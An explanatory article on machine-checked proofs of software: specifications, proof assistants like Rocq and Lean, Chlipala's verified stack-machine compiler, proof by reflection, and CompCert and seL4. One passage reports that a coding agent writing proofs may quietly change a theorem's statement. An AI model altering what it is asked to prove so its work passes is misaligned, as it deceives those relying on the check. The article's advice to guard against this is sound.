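# Machine-checked proofs of software: Adam Chlipala's certified systems, the state of verified software, and the reach of such proofs into AI

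## How a proof assistant checks a program

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof. People or other programs write the definitions, theorems and proofs in it. Mathematicians use proof assistants on arguments too long or intricate for a human referee. Computer scientists use them on software. They define mathematically what a program does when it runs, write down in logic what it ought to do, and prove that the two agree for every possible input. Programs that come with such a proof are usually called "verified software" or "certified software".

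Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, builds systems of this kind with his group and teaches the method from a textbook, *Formal Reasoning About Programs* (2015). He compares the method to civil engineering, where engineers use mathematics to become highly certain that a bridge will not fall down, and says programmers should have their own mathematics for the same purpose. The textbook and most of Chlipala's work use the proof assistant Rocq, which was called Coq until recently and comes mainly from Inria, the French national computer-science laboratory.

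To judge a proof about software, a reader needs to know exactly what the theorem states, what else must be correct for it to hold for the running program, how much work the proof took, and which failures it doesn't cover. A function that sorts a list of numbers is a small example that illustrates most of these points.

### Testing, proof and the specification

Insertion sort works the way many people arrange a hand of cards. It sets aside the first number in a list, sorts the rest by the same method, then puts the first number in its place among them. The chapter *Sort* in *Software Foundations*, an online textbook for Rocq, implements this as two short functions, `insert` and `sort`, and includes one test, which checks that sorting 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5 produces 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 9.

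That test covers one list. There are 2^320 lists of ten 32-bit numbers, roughly a 2 followed by 96 zeros, and nobody will ever run the function on more than a tiny fraction of them. So programmers choose their tests carefully and write many of them, but even a large set of tests only samples the possible inputs. SQLite, a small database system with a reputation for quality, has about 155,000 lines of code and about 92 million lines of tests, according to the essay *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*.

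A proof covers all lists, whatever their length. But it shows only that the program meets its specification, a precise statement in logic of what the program must do, and somebody has to write that specification.

"The output is in order" is a natural first specification for a sorting program, but it is too weak. *Software Foundations* defines "in order" with three rules: the empty list is in order, a list with one number is in order, and a list that begins with x and then y is in order if x is at most y and the list from y onwards is in order. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification by the first rule. Rocq would correctly accept a proof of this, which takes only a line or two.

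The fix is to also require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with each number occurring exactly as often as in the input. This condition alone would be just as weak, since a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for each input. Suppose two lists, A and B, are both in order and are both rearrangements of the same input. They then contain the same numbers, each the same number of times. An ordered list starts with its smallest number, so A and B start with the same number. If we remove one copy of that number from each, the remaining lists are still in order and still contain the same numbers, so they also start with the same number. Repeating this step uses up both lists without finding a difference, so A and B are identical.

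The wording of the second condition matters. If it had been "every number in the input occurs in the output, and vice versa", a program could turn 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2 and pass. The argument also works only for plain numbers. When a program sorts customer records by surname, two customers called Smith may come out in either order, and anyone who cares about their order has to add a third condition.

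Even a specification that fixes the output completely can leave out things that people want. This one does not cover speed, so the theorem holds even though insertion sort makes about 500 billion comparisons on a million numbers in descending order. Omissions that affect security can be subtler. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* recounts how Paul Kocher discovered years ago that one can work out the secret keys inside a cryptographic device from the power it draws or the time it takes. A leak of this sort, through something the specification may not mention, is called a side channel, and a proof that the device computes the correct output does not rule one out.

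It is impossible to prove that a specification is the right one, because it would have to be compared with an informal wish in somebody's head. *Software Foundations* quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis on this: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." People can still gather evidence that a specification is right. One way is to write it twice and prove that the two versions agree. For sorting, the second version might compare every pair of positions in the list instead of only neighbours. Another way is to run the program on thousands of random lists and check the specified property on each output before trying to prove anything. A failure means that either the program or the property is wrong.

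For larger programs, the specification takes real work to write. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, describes a small verified SAT solver, a program that decides whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The solver's specification was simple, but proving that the solver met it required an invariant, a property that holds at every step of the run. The invariant took about 50 lines, and Spiwack got it wrong at first.

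### Propositions as types

A machine can check a proof only if it is written in a rigid form. Rocq represents proofs as programs, and so does Lean, a newer proof assistant and programming language.

Most programmers know types as labels such as "number" or "list of numbers", which let a compiler reject nonsense like multiplying a list by a name. The logician Haskell Curry and later William Howard noticed that propositions can also serve as types. A proof is then a program whose type is the proposition it proves, so checking the proof means checking the program's type.

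The translation goes connective by connective. A proof of "A and B" is a pair, with a proof of A on the left and a proof of B on the right. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Take the statement "if A and B, then B and A". Its proof must be a function that receives a pair and returns a pair with the types the other way round:

    swap (a, b) = (b, a)

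This one line is the whole proof. If someone had written `(a, b)` on the right, the result would have the type "A and B", and the checker would reject it because the types would not match.

A statement that every list has some property is also a function type. A proof of it takes any list and returns a proof that this list has the property, so a finite proof can cover infinitely many lists. A function can also return a proof along with its result. In *Verified Insertion Sort in Rocq*, Frade gives the sorting function a type that requires the output to be an ordered rearrangement of the input, so the function returns a list and a proof that the list meets this requirement.

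Programs used as proofs must all terminate. A false proposition is a type with no values, but a function that runs forever never has to produce a value, so one could give it any type, including a false proposition, and it would count as a proof. Rocq therefore accepts a recursive function only if each recursive call works on a smaller piece of the data, such as the tail of a list. Self-reference is a less obvious danger. In a simpler version of Rocq's logic, where the type of all types is a member of itself, one can write a program that never ends and so prove anything. Such a program is hard to write by accident. Chlipala reports that the shortest known example had 2,039 symbols after a simplification in 1995. Rocq rules it out by arranging types in an endless series of levels, each a member of the next.

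### A proof by induction

Nearly every proof about software uses induction, and lists are a good place to see it. A list is either empty, written `[]`, or it has a first element h followed by a shorter list t, written `h :: t`. Functions on lists follow the same division. Here is one that joins two lists and one that measures length:

    join [] ys        = ys
    join (h :: t) ys  = h :: join t ys

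    length []         = 0
    length (h :: t)   = 1 + length t

The theorem is that for all lists xs and ys, the length of `join xs ys` is the length of xs plus the length of ys. In the lecture *Did I get it right?*, Walker (2020) proves it by induction on xs, with one case for each form xs can take.

If xs is empty:

    length (join [] ys)
      = length ys                      (first line of join)
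      = 0 + length ys                  (arithmetic)
      = length [] + length ys          (first line of length)

If xs is `h :: t`, we may assume that the theorem holds for the shorter list t, that is, `length (join t ys) = length t + length ys`. This assumption is the induction hypothesis.

    length (join (h :: t) ys)
      = length (h :: join t ys)        (second line of join)
      = 1 + length (join t ys)         (second line of length)
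      = 1 + (length t + length ys)     (induction hypothesis)
      = (1 + length t) + length ys     (arithmetic)
      = length (h :: t) + length ys    (second line of length)

The assumption is valid because t is always shorter than the original list. The theorem holds for the empty list by the first case, so it holds for lists of one element by the second case, then for lists of two, and so on for every length. If proofs are programs, an inductive proof is a recursive program. Given a list of three elements, it calls itself on the last two, then on the last one, then on the empty list, where it stops.

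The proof uses induction on xs rather than ys because `join` takes apart its first argument and leaves the second alone. Splitting ys into cases would not let the definitions simplify anything. Walker remarks that choosing the right variable may be the hardest part of the proof and sometimes takes trial and error.

The correctness proof for insertion sort has the same structure. A first induction shows that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it ordered. A second induction, on the input of `sort`, shows that the output is ordered. The empty list is already ordered. For a list `h :: t`, the induction hypothesis is that sorting `t` gives an ordered list, and inserting `h` into that list keeps it ordered by the first result. Two more short inductions show that neither function drops numbers or adds extra ones.

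### Tactics and the proof checker

Written out as a program with all its types, even the proof about `join` is tedious. Nobody writes large proofs that way. People write tactics, commands or small programs that build part of a proof automatically. In Rocq, a script for the theorem above can look like this:

Theorem length_join : forall xs ys,
      length (join xs ys) = length xs + length ys.
    Proof.
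      intros xs ys. induction xs as [| h t IH]; simpl.
      - reflexivity.
      - rewrite IH. reflexivity.
    Qed.

The tactic `induction` splits the goal into the two cases and names the induction hypothesis `IH`. `simpl` then simplifies each case using the definitions of `join` and `length`. In the first case, this makes both sides of the goal identical, and `reflexivity` closes it. In the second, `rewrite IH` replaces the left side of the hypothesis with its right side, which makes both sides of the goal identical, and `reflexivity` closes this case too. Rocq displays the remaining goals as a person works through the script.

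Some tactics do far more than this and can decide a whole class of statements. Rocq has one for equations and inequalities between whole numbers that involve only addition, subtraction and multiplication by constants. Users can also write their own tactics. In another textbook, *Certified Programming with Dependent Types*, Chlipala teaches beginners to write short, automated proofs from the start instead of leaving them as an advanced topic. Many of the printed proofs in *Formal Reasoning About Programs* are also short, often a single sentence such as "By induction on the structure of e", with the details in the accompanying Rocq files.

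A tactic may contain bugs, call outside programs or run forever, but none of this can make a false theorem pass. In Rocq, a tactic produces only a proof term, which is a proof in the form of a program, and at `Qed` a separate component called the proof checker checks that term from the beginning. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines Lean's proof checker as the minimum machinery required to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Designers aim to keep the checker small because people have to trust it and can only do so if they can read it. HOL Light, a proof assistant for mathematics, is the extreme case. Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof* notes that its checker has fewer than 500 lines, few enough to check by hand. Rocq and Lean have richer logics and larger checkers.

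Robin Milner's proof assistant LCF gets the same protection by an older method, making "theorem" a data type whose values only the rules of inference can produce. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) points out a drawback of this method, which is that a sceptic has to trust the code that implements these rules because the system produces no certificate for anyone else to check. Proof terms are such certificates, so a second team can write its own checker and run it on the same proof.

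Checking a proof term is a mechanical procedure that always ends in yes or no, so it makes no difference who wrote the proof. No general procedure exists for finding proofs, but the search can be left to a student, a stranger or a language model. Lean has a tool called Comparator for this arrangement. One party writes a file with the theorem and a placeholder for the proof, and the other submits a file with a proof. Comparator checks that the submission proves that theorem using only permitted axioms, and it can also run a second, independent checker. The person who wants the theorem still has to read its statement. Spiwack, who let a coding agent write his proofs, recommends keeping the important statements visibly separate from the proofs, since an agent may quietly change a statement.

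### Other proof assistants, and tools built on solvers

Rocq, Lean and Isabelle are the most important proof assistants for software. Yao (2026) describes their backgrounds in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*. Isabelle was used for the proof of the operating-system kernel seL4. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and by 2025 its community library held over two million lines of mathematics. Tactics in Lean 4 are ordinary Lean programs, whereas Rocq has a separate tactic language.

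In Dafny, F* and Verus, by contrast, the programmer annotates the code with conditions, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (lists)* uses Why3, a tool of this kind, on the sorting example. The four lines above the code of `insert` specify that the input must be an ordered list, that the result must be ordered and have the right contents, and which list shrinks at each call.

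This saves a lot of labour when it works, but when the solver fails to find a proof, the programmer has to guess which hint to add. A small edit to the code can also turn a success into a timeout. Users have to trust the solver, which may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. A proof assistant requires more work for the easy steps, but it puts no limit on what one can state and prove, and a much smaller program makes the final check of the proof.

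### What remains to be trusted

Chlipala's textbook defines the trusted code base as the parts of a system where a bug could invalidate correctness. The term "trusted base" is a little wider and covers everything that must be right for a theorem to hold of the running system and that the proof does not itself cover. For the sorting function it contains:

- The proof checker. Rocq runs as an OCaml program, so the OCaml compiler, the operating system and the processor underneath the checker belong here too.
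- The axioms, statements that the logic or the user assumes without proof. If they contradict one another, everything becomes provable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so some trust in the logic is unavoidable.
- The specification, including every definition it uses. Lean's reference manual adds a warning for people who import other people's libraries: a malicious author could use Lean's flexible notation to change what a theorem statement means.
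- The semantics, a mathematical definition of what programs in a given language do when run. The numbers in the Rocq version of `sort` have no upper limit. If the program on the machine uses 32-bit numbers that wrap around, the theorem is about a different program. For a language like C, writing the semantics is a project in itself, because the official standard is hundreds of pages of English with gaps and ambiguities.
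- The compiler. The usual route from Rocq to a running program is extraction, an automatic translation into OCaml, which then needs an ordinary compiler. Normally neither step has a proof.
- The hardware, which has to execute the instructions as its manual describes. One list of things to trust, in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023), ends with magnets on the hard drive and cosmic rays.

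Checkers and specifications sometimes contain mistakes, and some have reached verified software that people use. But with enough work, a proof can remove an item from the trusted base. The seL4 project has a proof about the binary code, so on the processors it supports, users no longer need to trust the compiler and linker, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. According to the same page, the proof that secrets do not leak doesn't cover timing channels, because the hardware model omits them.

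Chlipala argues that verifying a system always leaves something to trust. Proving properties of C code directly removes the need to trust extraction, but the C compiler must still be trusted. One can then verify the compiler, the operating system and the processor, even down to circuits modelled with differential equations, and still have to trust a description of the laws of physics. He therefore calls it naive to suppose that some projects "prove the whole system" and others do not, since projects differ in which parts they trust without proof.

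## A small compiler proved correct, step by step

A compiler translates programs from one language into another, usually from a language people write into one a machine runs. A bug in a compiler can break correct code, so a proof about a compiler benefits every program it compiles. Chlipala reports that most of his projects involve proving a compiler correct in some way. In his recent writing on AI, he uses the example of a compiler that keeps improving itself.

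Chlipala studied at Carnegie Mellon and earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2007 under George Necula. He worked for some months as a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street and spent three years as a postdoc at Harvard before joining MIT in 2011. In his thesis, *Implementing Certified Programming Language Tools in Dependent Type Theory* (2007), he wrote programs and proofs together, whereas people usually write a program first and verify it afterwards. He tried this on tools that check x86 machine code for memory errors and on a compiler from a small functional language to an idealized assembly language with a garbage collector.

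Both of his textbooks came later. *Formal Reasoning About Programs* accompanies his graduate class at MIT and introduces Rocq alongside the theory of programming languages. *Certified Programming with Dependent Types* (MIT Press, 2013, also free online) is about engineering large proofs. Its first example is a compiler for arithmetic, small enough to prove correct on paper.

### Two languages and a translation

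In *Library Cpdt.StackMachine*, Chlipala begins with the source language. An expression is either a constant, `Const n`, or an operation on two smaller expressions, `Binop op a b`, where `op` is `Plus` or `Times`. In this form (2 + 3) × 4 becomes:

    Binop Times (Binop Plus (Const 2) (Const 3)) (Const 4)

The meaning of an expression is a number. With his names simplified a little, the definition is:

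    value (Const n)       = n
    value (Binop op a b)  = apply op (value a) (value b)

    apply Plus x y        = x + y
    apply Times x y       = x * y

These lines are the semantics of the source language. They also work as an interpreter, so one can run them on examples.

The target language belongs to a machine that keeps its numbers on a stack and works only at the top. The instruction `Push n` puts a number on the stack. `Do op` takes the top two numbers off, combines them and puts the result back. A machine program is a list of instructions, and a stack is a list of numbers with the top one first:

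    run [] s                        = s
    run (Push n :: p) s             = run p (n :: s)
    run (Do op :: p) (x :: y :: s)  = run p (apply op x y :: s)
    run (Do op :: p) s              = failure    (if s has fewer than two numbers)

The last line is there because a function in Rocq has to return something for every input, including a program that tries to add two numbers when the stack holds only one.

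The compiler takes two lines. The symbol `++` joins two lists, as `join` did earlier:

    compile (Const n)       = Push n :: []
    compile (Binop op a b)  = compile b ++ compile a ++ (Do op :: [])

The compiler translates the second operand first, so that the first operand ends up on top of the stack, where `Do` reads it. The order doesn't matter for addition and multiplication, but it would for subtraction.

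For (2 + 3) × 4, the compiler first emits code for 4, then the code for 2 + 3, then the multiplication. The code for 2 + 3 consists of a push of 3, a push of 2 and an addition. Starting from an empty stack, the machine does this:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| `Push 4` | 4 |
| `Push 3` | 3, 4 |
| `Push 2` | 2, 3, 4 |
| `Do Plus` | 5, 4 |
| `Do Times` | 20 |

The machine ends with 20 on the stack and nothing else, and `value` also gives 20.

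### The theorem and the failed first attempt

The theorem says that this works for every expression e:

    run (compile e) [] = value e :: []

The theorem rules out wrong answers, leftover numbers and failures from an empty stack. To accept it, a reader has to agree with the definitions of `value`, `run` and `apply`, but does not have to understand `compile`. It leaves out much that matters in a real compiler. Expressions arrive as trees, so there is no parser to verify. Numbers and the stack can grow without limit, and the theorem allows the compiler to emit needlessly long code.

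Even in a compiler this small, the definitions are worth checking carefully. Before starting the proof, Chlipala tries three expressions: 42, 2 + 2 and (2 + 2) × 7. If he had mistakenly defined `Plus` as multiplication, all three would still have given the expected answers, because 2 × 2 is also 4. The proof would also have succeeded, because both languages use the same `apply` and would have been wrong in the same way. The expression (2 + 3) × 4 would have exposed the mistake by giving 24 instead of 20.

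The natural way to prove the theorem is induction on e. The first case is easy: pushing n onto an empty stack leaves n. In the second case e is `Binop op a b`, and there are two induction hypotheses, one for each smaller expression:

    run (compile a) [] = value a :: []
    run (compile b) [] = value b :: []

The goal is about this run:

    run (compile b ++ compile a ++ (Do op :: [])) []

Neither hypothesis applies, because each covers only code that starts on an empty stack and has no code after it. The code for b starts on an empty stack, but more code follows it. The code for a also has code after it, and it starts on a stack that already holds the value of b.

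Rearranging the argument does not close this gap. If the machine also had an instruction `Clear`, which empties the stack, and the compiler put one before every `Push`, the code for each constant would still satisfy the theorem, since clearing an empty stack does nothing. But the code for 2 + 3 would push 3, clear it, push 2 and then fail at the addition. So the hypotheses for a and b can both be true while the conclusion for their sum is false. The proof must also establish that the code for a leaves alone whatever was already on the stack.

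### A stronger statement with an easier proof

The remedy is to prove something more general. For every expression e, every program p that might follow and every starting stack s:

    run (compile e ++ p) s = run p (value e :: s)

Running the code for e and then p has the same result as putting the value of e on the stack and then running p. If p fails, both runs fail.

For a constant, the definitions are enough:

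    run (compile (Const n) ++ p) s
      = run (Push n :: p) s                           (compile)
      = run p (n :: s)                                (run)
      = run p (value (Const n) :: s)                  (value)

For an operation, the induction hypotheses now have the right form:

    run (compile (Binop op a b) ++ p) s
      = run (compile b ++ (compile a ++ (Do op :: p))) s     (compile, regrouping)
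      = run (compile a ++ (Do op :: p)) (value b :: s)       (hypothesis for b)
      = run (Do op :: p) (value a :: value b :: s)           (hypothesis for a)
      = run p (apply op (value a) (value b) :: s)            (run)
      = run p (value (Binop op a b) :: s)                    (value)

The second line regroups the joined lists, which is allowed because (x ++ y) ++ z and x ++ (y ++ z) are the same list. The hypothesis for b then applies with everything after the code for b as p. The hypothesis for a applies with a different following program and stack. Both steps work only because the hypotheses hold for all programs and stacks, so in Rocq the induction has to come before fixing p and s.

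The original theorem follows in one step, by taking both p and s to be empty. Joining an empty list to the code changes nothing, and running an empty program leaves the stack as it is, with the value of e as its only number.

This is called strengthening the induction hypothesis, and it is routine in proofs about programs. A stronger statement takes more work to prove in each case, but it also provides a stronger induction hypothesis to use. Xavier Leroy, who led the project behind the verified C compiler CompCert, teaches with a similar example, *Module demo*, that also includes variables and subtraction. Its proof needs a strengthened statement too. Leroy's compiler translates the left operand first and handles subtraction by negating the right operand and then adding.

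Chlipala first proves the stronger statement in Rocq with 21 separate commands, which follow the derivation above but also include a lot of unfolding and refolding of definitions. Then he throws the script away and replaces it with one line:

    induction e; crush.

The semicolon makes Rocq run the second tactic on every case the first one produces. `crush`, a tactic from the book's own library, repeatedly simplifies, rewrites with known equations and tries standard logical steps. Its equations already include the rule for regrouping lists, so it proves both cases without help. A person still has to choose the statement to prove and decide to use induction on e.

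### Types that carry part of the specification

The second compiler in the same chapter handles truth values as well as numbers, and adds the operations "equal" and "less than". A program could now go wrong by multiplying a number by "true". Chlipala rules this out with dependent types, which are types that can refer to values. A common example is the type of arrays of length n, which lets a type checker reject an access past the end of an array before the program runs.

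Here, the type of each machine instruction describes the stack before and after it:

    Push a number     s                →  Nat :: s
    Do Plus           Nat :: Nat :: s  →  Nat :: s
    Do LessThan       Nat :: Nat :: s  →  Bool :: s

Two pieces of code fit together only if the first leaves the stack that the second requires. The compiler's type also requires it to translate an expression of type t into code that turns any stack s into `t :: s`. If Chlipala had forgotten to emit the code for the second operand, Rocq would have rejected the compiler's definition. The function that runs machine programs no longer needs a failure case, because a program that could fail doesn't belong to the type of machine programs.

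A compiler that replaced every numeric constant with 0 would still type-check, so Chlipala also proves a theorem about values. His strengthened statement says that the compiled code, started on any stack, leaves that stack unchanged with the expression's value on top. Unlike the earlier one, it doesn't mention the code that follows. At first, `induction e; crush` gets stuck on a goal about joined programs. He proves separately that running two joined programs is the same as running one and then the other. Once he registers this fact as a hint for `crush`, the same line works.

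In *Library Cpdt.Intro*, Chlipala argues that dependent types often let people write certified programs without writing anything that looks like a proof. This works well, he says, when the reasoning follows the structure of the program. But the correctness proof of a realistic compiler usually proceeds by induction on the steps of a program's execution, which bear no simple relation to the compiler's code, so someone has to write an explicit proof.

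Dependent types can also be inconvenient. In the typed example, the obvious way to define what an instruction does to a stack causes a type error in Rocq. Rocq accepts a version that does the same thing but returns a function that takes the stack, for reasons the book explains much later. In *An Introduction to Programming and Proving with Dependent Types in Coq*, Chlipala (2010) presented dependent types and programmable automation as the system's two distinctive features, but conceded that few of its users made much use of either.

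### Proofs that adapt when the program changes

Software changes often, and a proof that breaks at every change isn't worth the effort. In *Library Cpdt.Large*, Chlipala makes this case with another small language, which at first has only constants and addition. A function `times k e` multiplies every constant in the expression e by k, and the theorem is that this multiplies the value of the whole expression by k.

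He first writes a step-by-step script and then tests it with small changes. Renaming the variable e to x breaks the script, because it refers to induction hypotheses that Rocq had named after e. Next he introduces a bug in `times` that adds 1 to each constant. The theorem is now false and the script fails, but the error message reports a missing hypothesis instead of a false equation. The tactic `trivial`, which had proved the first case, never reports failure. It leaves the false equation unproved, and Rocq then applies the commands for the second case to the first.

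Adding multiplication to the language causes bigger problems for the proof script. The function now has to scale only one factor of a product, and the induction has three cases. Even a script with its commands grouped by case stops with an error because it expects two cases. Someone has to work out where the new case belongs and write the steps for it. Chlipala registers the distributive law as a hint and proves the three-case version with `induction e; crush`.

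A common complaint is that readers can't learn from such a line why the theorem is true. Chlipala replies that other people's step-by-step scripts are almost always unreadable anyway, and that ideas standard automation can find are not very big. He wants the important ideas stated as lemmas and given to the automation as hints. In one of his examples, `crush` gets stuck while proving that regrouping sums and products preserves an expression's value. It needs the fact that if b × c = d, then a × b × c = a × d. He could have finished the goal by hand with one more command, but he instead states the fact as a lemma, where a reader can see it, and adds it as a hint.

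Isabelle's proof language, Isar, takes the opposite approach. Its scripts spell out each case and intermediate statement, which makes them much easier to read. Chlipala grants this, but he thinks large verifications need automation written for the particular theorem, which Isar leaves outside its scope. His argument is strongest for compilers and similar programs, where a proof may have dozens of nearly identical cases. It is weaker for mathematics, where individual steps tend to be more interesting, and he doesn't insist on it there. In the same chapter, he proves three facts about groups entirely by hand, because the proofs are short and unlikely to change.

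### Proof by reflection

Automation of this kind still has to produce a proof term, and proof terms can be very large. Chlipala's example in *Library Cpdt.Reflection* is a proof that 256 is even. Two rules define evenness: 0 is even, and if n is even then so is n + 2. A tactic that applies these rules repeatedly produces a proof that uses the first rule once and the second 128 times. Each use of the second rule also records its value of n, and Rocq's basic numbers are in unary, so 254 is 254 nested "successor" symbols around a zero. Written out in full, the recorded numbers alone take 16,256 of these symbols. Rocq can share repeated parts in memory, but the proof still grows faster than the number.

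It would be easier to run a program that checks whether a number is even. Proof by reflection allows exactly this, without adding the program to the trusted base. It takes three steps:

1. Write the checking program in Rocq's own language and prove once that whenever it answers "yes", the number is even.
2. Offer as the proof for 256 a short term that amounts to "run the program on 256 and use the proof that comes with its answer".
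3. Let the proof checker evaluate that term. It gets "yes", together with a proof that 256 is even, and accepts.

For 255, the program doesn't return "yes", so the term doesn't have the required type and the checker rejects it. This works because Rocq's proof checker can run programs. It treats two expressions as equal when they compute to the same result, and the last step of the stack machine proof uses this too.

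Most useful statements have more structure than "256 is even". Suppose the goal is a + b + c + d = a + (b + c) + d, where + is any operation for which grouping makes no difference. A program inside the logic cannot inspect how a proposition is written, so a tactic first translates both sides into trees, much like the compiler's source expressions. This step is called reification. A verified function then flattens each tree into a list of its variables. Both lists are a, b, c, d, and a theorem, proved once for all such trees, says that two trees with the same list have the same value. If the tactic translates a goal wrongly, the result doesn't match the goal and the checker rejects it.

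Malecha explains in *computational reflection primer* that reflection drastically shrinks the proof term and makes it much faster to check, because the term no longer has to record the individual steps of a computation. Rocq's standard tactics for algebraic equations, `ring` and `field`, extend this method. Chlipala's *Publications* lists his group's use of it to verify programs that change memory as they run, as well as a 2018 paper on doing the translation step faster, in two lines of tactic code.

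Reflection takes more preparation than a tactic because someone has to write the checking program and prove it correct. That work is worthwhile only if there are many goals of the same kind to prove.

### When the automation is slow or gets stuck

The main objection to Chlipala's style is that its automation hides so many steps that it is hard to repair when it fails, and it can become very slow. He gives good examples of both problems in *Library Cpdt.Large*.

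In one example, somebody proves that a factor x in a product may be replaced by x + 1 − 1, which is true but useless, and registers it as a rewriting hint. The proof about regrouping sums and products then stops working, because `crush` applies the new rule and changes the goal so that the helpful lemma no longer fits it. The user sees only an unsolved goal with a strange "+ 1 − 1" in it, which may not help much in a development with hundreds of hints. To find the cause, Chlipala runs the automation separately on each case, prints a trace of everything it did on the one that fails, and replays the trace in pieces until he finds the bad step. When he wrote the chapter, the command that prints the trace no longer worked in the latest version of Rocq.

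In the other example, a search that may use the transitivity of equality (if x = y and y = z, then x = z) proves a small lemma in 0.07 seconds. Chlipala then adds one harmless assumption, that equal inputs to a function give equal outputs, and the same search takes 1.26 seconds, about 18 times as long. The search tries the new assumption first, which leads to an unprovable goal, and it explores an exponentially growing tree of ways to chain equalities together before abandoning that goal. Importing a library can cause the same slowdown, because it brings in the library's hints along with its theorems.

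He advises people to explore a new proof by hand and automate it once they see a pattern. In a proof about an optimization that simplifies expressions, he first chooses ten case splits by hand, then replaces them with a loop of three rules. He also recommends keeping hints in named collections that Rocq uses only on request, and saving memory by having Rocq finish parts of a large proof as separate lemmas. The problems this advice addresses slow the work, but they cannot make Rocq accept a false theorem.

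For the opaque failures I find no reason to doubt that this advice works for a careful expert.

Speed has been harder to fix, and the best evidence comes from Chlipala's own students. Gross, whose MIT thesis *Performance Engineering of Proof-Based Software* Chlipala supervised, had to build a new rewriting engine and a faster method of reification to make large proofs practical. According to the talk proposal *10 Years of Superlinear Slowness in Coq*, the way Rocq handles variables and assumptions makes it "unusably slow" for proofs about cryptographic algorithms such as ChaCha20. Rosario (2025), in a master's thesis that Chlipala also supervised, calls verifying large programs in Rocq or Lean "painfully slow" and looks for the cause in the proof engine, the part of a proof assistant that constructs proofs.

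Lean has newer automation in the same spirit as `crush`. Its tactic `grind` collects facts on a kind of shared whiteboard, merges terms known to be equal, and lets several specialized solvers add to the whiteboard. It produces ordinary proof terms. But the same slides from Lean (2026) list an unsolved problem with larger programs. Tools that turn code and its specification into a list of statements to prove have "not scaled so far" inside proof assistants.

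Chlipala says the speed of theorem-proving tools ends up limiting most of the student research projects he supervises at MIT. He would like to see as much effort go into building chips and software for proof as has gone into hardware for machine learning.

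## CompCert and seL4, a verified compiler and a verified operating-system kernel

The history of verified compilers begins in 1967, when John McCarthy and James Painter published a correctness proof for a compiler of arithmetic expressions, much like Chlipala's first example. Robin Milner and Richard Weyhrauch checked such a proof by machine in 1972. Over the next three decades, researchers verified many small compilers and single optimizations, but the compilers and operating systems that people used every day were checked only by testing.

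Two projects then reached a useful size within a few years of each other. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a C compiler that he and his colleagues at Inria wrote and proved correct in Rocq. In 2009, a team in Sydney used Isabelle to finish a proof about the operating-system kernel seL4. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives the full account of that proof and the work that followed it.

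### From C to assembly in fourteen passes

The first CompCert translated a large subset of C into assembly code for PowerPC, a processor family that Leroy chose because it is popular in avionics. The compiler makes 14 passes over a program and takes it through eight intermediate languages. Some passes optimize a program without leaving its language, and others move it to the next one:

| Language | What is new at this stage |
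|---|---|
| C#minor | Operations no longer depend on types, and all loops have one simple form |
| Cminor | Simple local variables no longer occupy memory |
| CminorSel | Operations match the instructions of the processor |
| RTL | The program is a graph of instructions that work on an unlimited supply of temporary variables |
| LTL | Processor registers and stack slots replace the temporaries |
| LTLin | The graph has become a list with labels and jumps |
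| Linear | Explicit instructions move values between the stack and the registers |
| Mach | Every value on the stack has a fixed position |
| PowerPC assembly | The output |

Leroy calls the compiler unremarkable, textbook technology from the early 1990s. The new part is that each of these languages has a semantics in Rocq and each pass has a proof that it preserves the program's meaning. Many of the languages differ only slightly, because Leroy found it easier to prove things about several similar languages than about subsets of one big language. The proofs are easy to combine, since two passes that each preserve behaviour also preserve it when run in sequence.

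### What the theorem covers

A C program does more than return a value, so Leroy needs a broader notion of meaning than the one used for the arithmetic compiler. A program's behaviour consists of its sequence of inputs and outputs, together with whether it stops, runs forever, or "goes wrong" by performing an operation with no defined result, such as reading past the end of an array.

It would be too strict to require that the source program and the compiled program always behave identically. Suppose a program divides by zero and never uses the result. A good compiler deletes the useless division, so the source goes wrong and the compiled code doesn't. Leroy's theorem leaves room for this:

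    if    the compiler accepts program S and produces code C,
    and   S runs with behaviour B,
    and   B is not "going wrong",
    then  C runs with behaviour B.

The first condition lets the compiler reject programs. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so ordinary testing is needed to find out whether CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

The third condition matters more in practice. If a program writes past the end of an array, the theorem guarantees nothing about the compiled code, even for parts of the program unrelated to the array. C programs contain many such mistakes, and CompCert doesn't repair them. Leroy reduces the problem a little by specifying some behavior that the C standard leaves open, including the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression and the result when a signed integer overflows.

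CompCert's source and target languages are deterministic, meaning that a program has exactly one behaviour for given inputs. So if C has behaviour B, it has no other. Determinism also makes the proof easier, since Leroy can show that the compiled code matches the source program step by step.

Because of the theorem, people who verify C programs don't have to trust most of the compiler. Anything they have proved about the observable behaviour of the source also holds for the assembly code.

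### A simulation proof for register allocation

Leroy explains the proof method on the pass that assigns temporaries to processor registers. A processor has only a few registers, so temporaries have to share them. Here is a small program before and after the pass:

    a = input          r = input
    b = a + 1          r = r + 1
    c = b * 2          r = r * 2
    return c           return r

The three temporaries on the left share the register r on the right. We can use a simulation proof to show that both programs return the same number. We first define when a state of the left program matches a state of the right program, and this definition takes nearly all the thought. Then we show that whenever two states match and the left program takes a step, the right program can take a step with the same inputs and outputs, and the new states match. By induction, the programs stay matched for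 the whole run.

The obvious definition, that each temporary has the same value as its register, is too strict because this correct translation violates it. If the input is 5, then after the second line a is 5, b is 6 and r is 6, so a no longer agrees with its register.

The program doesn't read the temporary a after the second line, so its value no longer matters. Compiler writers call a temporary "live" if the program may still read its current value, and Leroy requires only live temporaries to agree with their registers. After the second line only b is live, and b and r are both 6. After the third line only c is live, and c and r are both 12. With this definition, the rest of the proof is a routine check of each kind of instruction.

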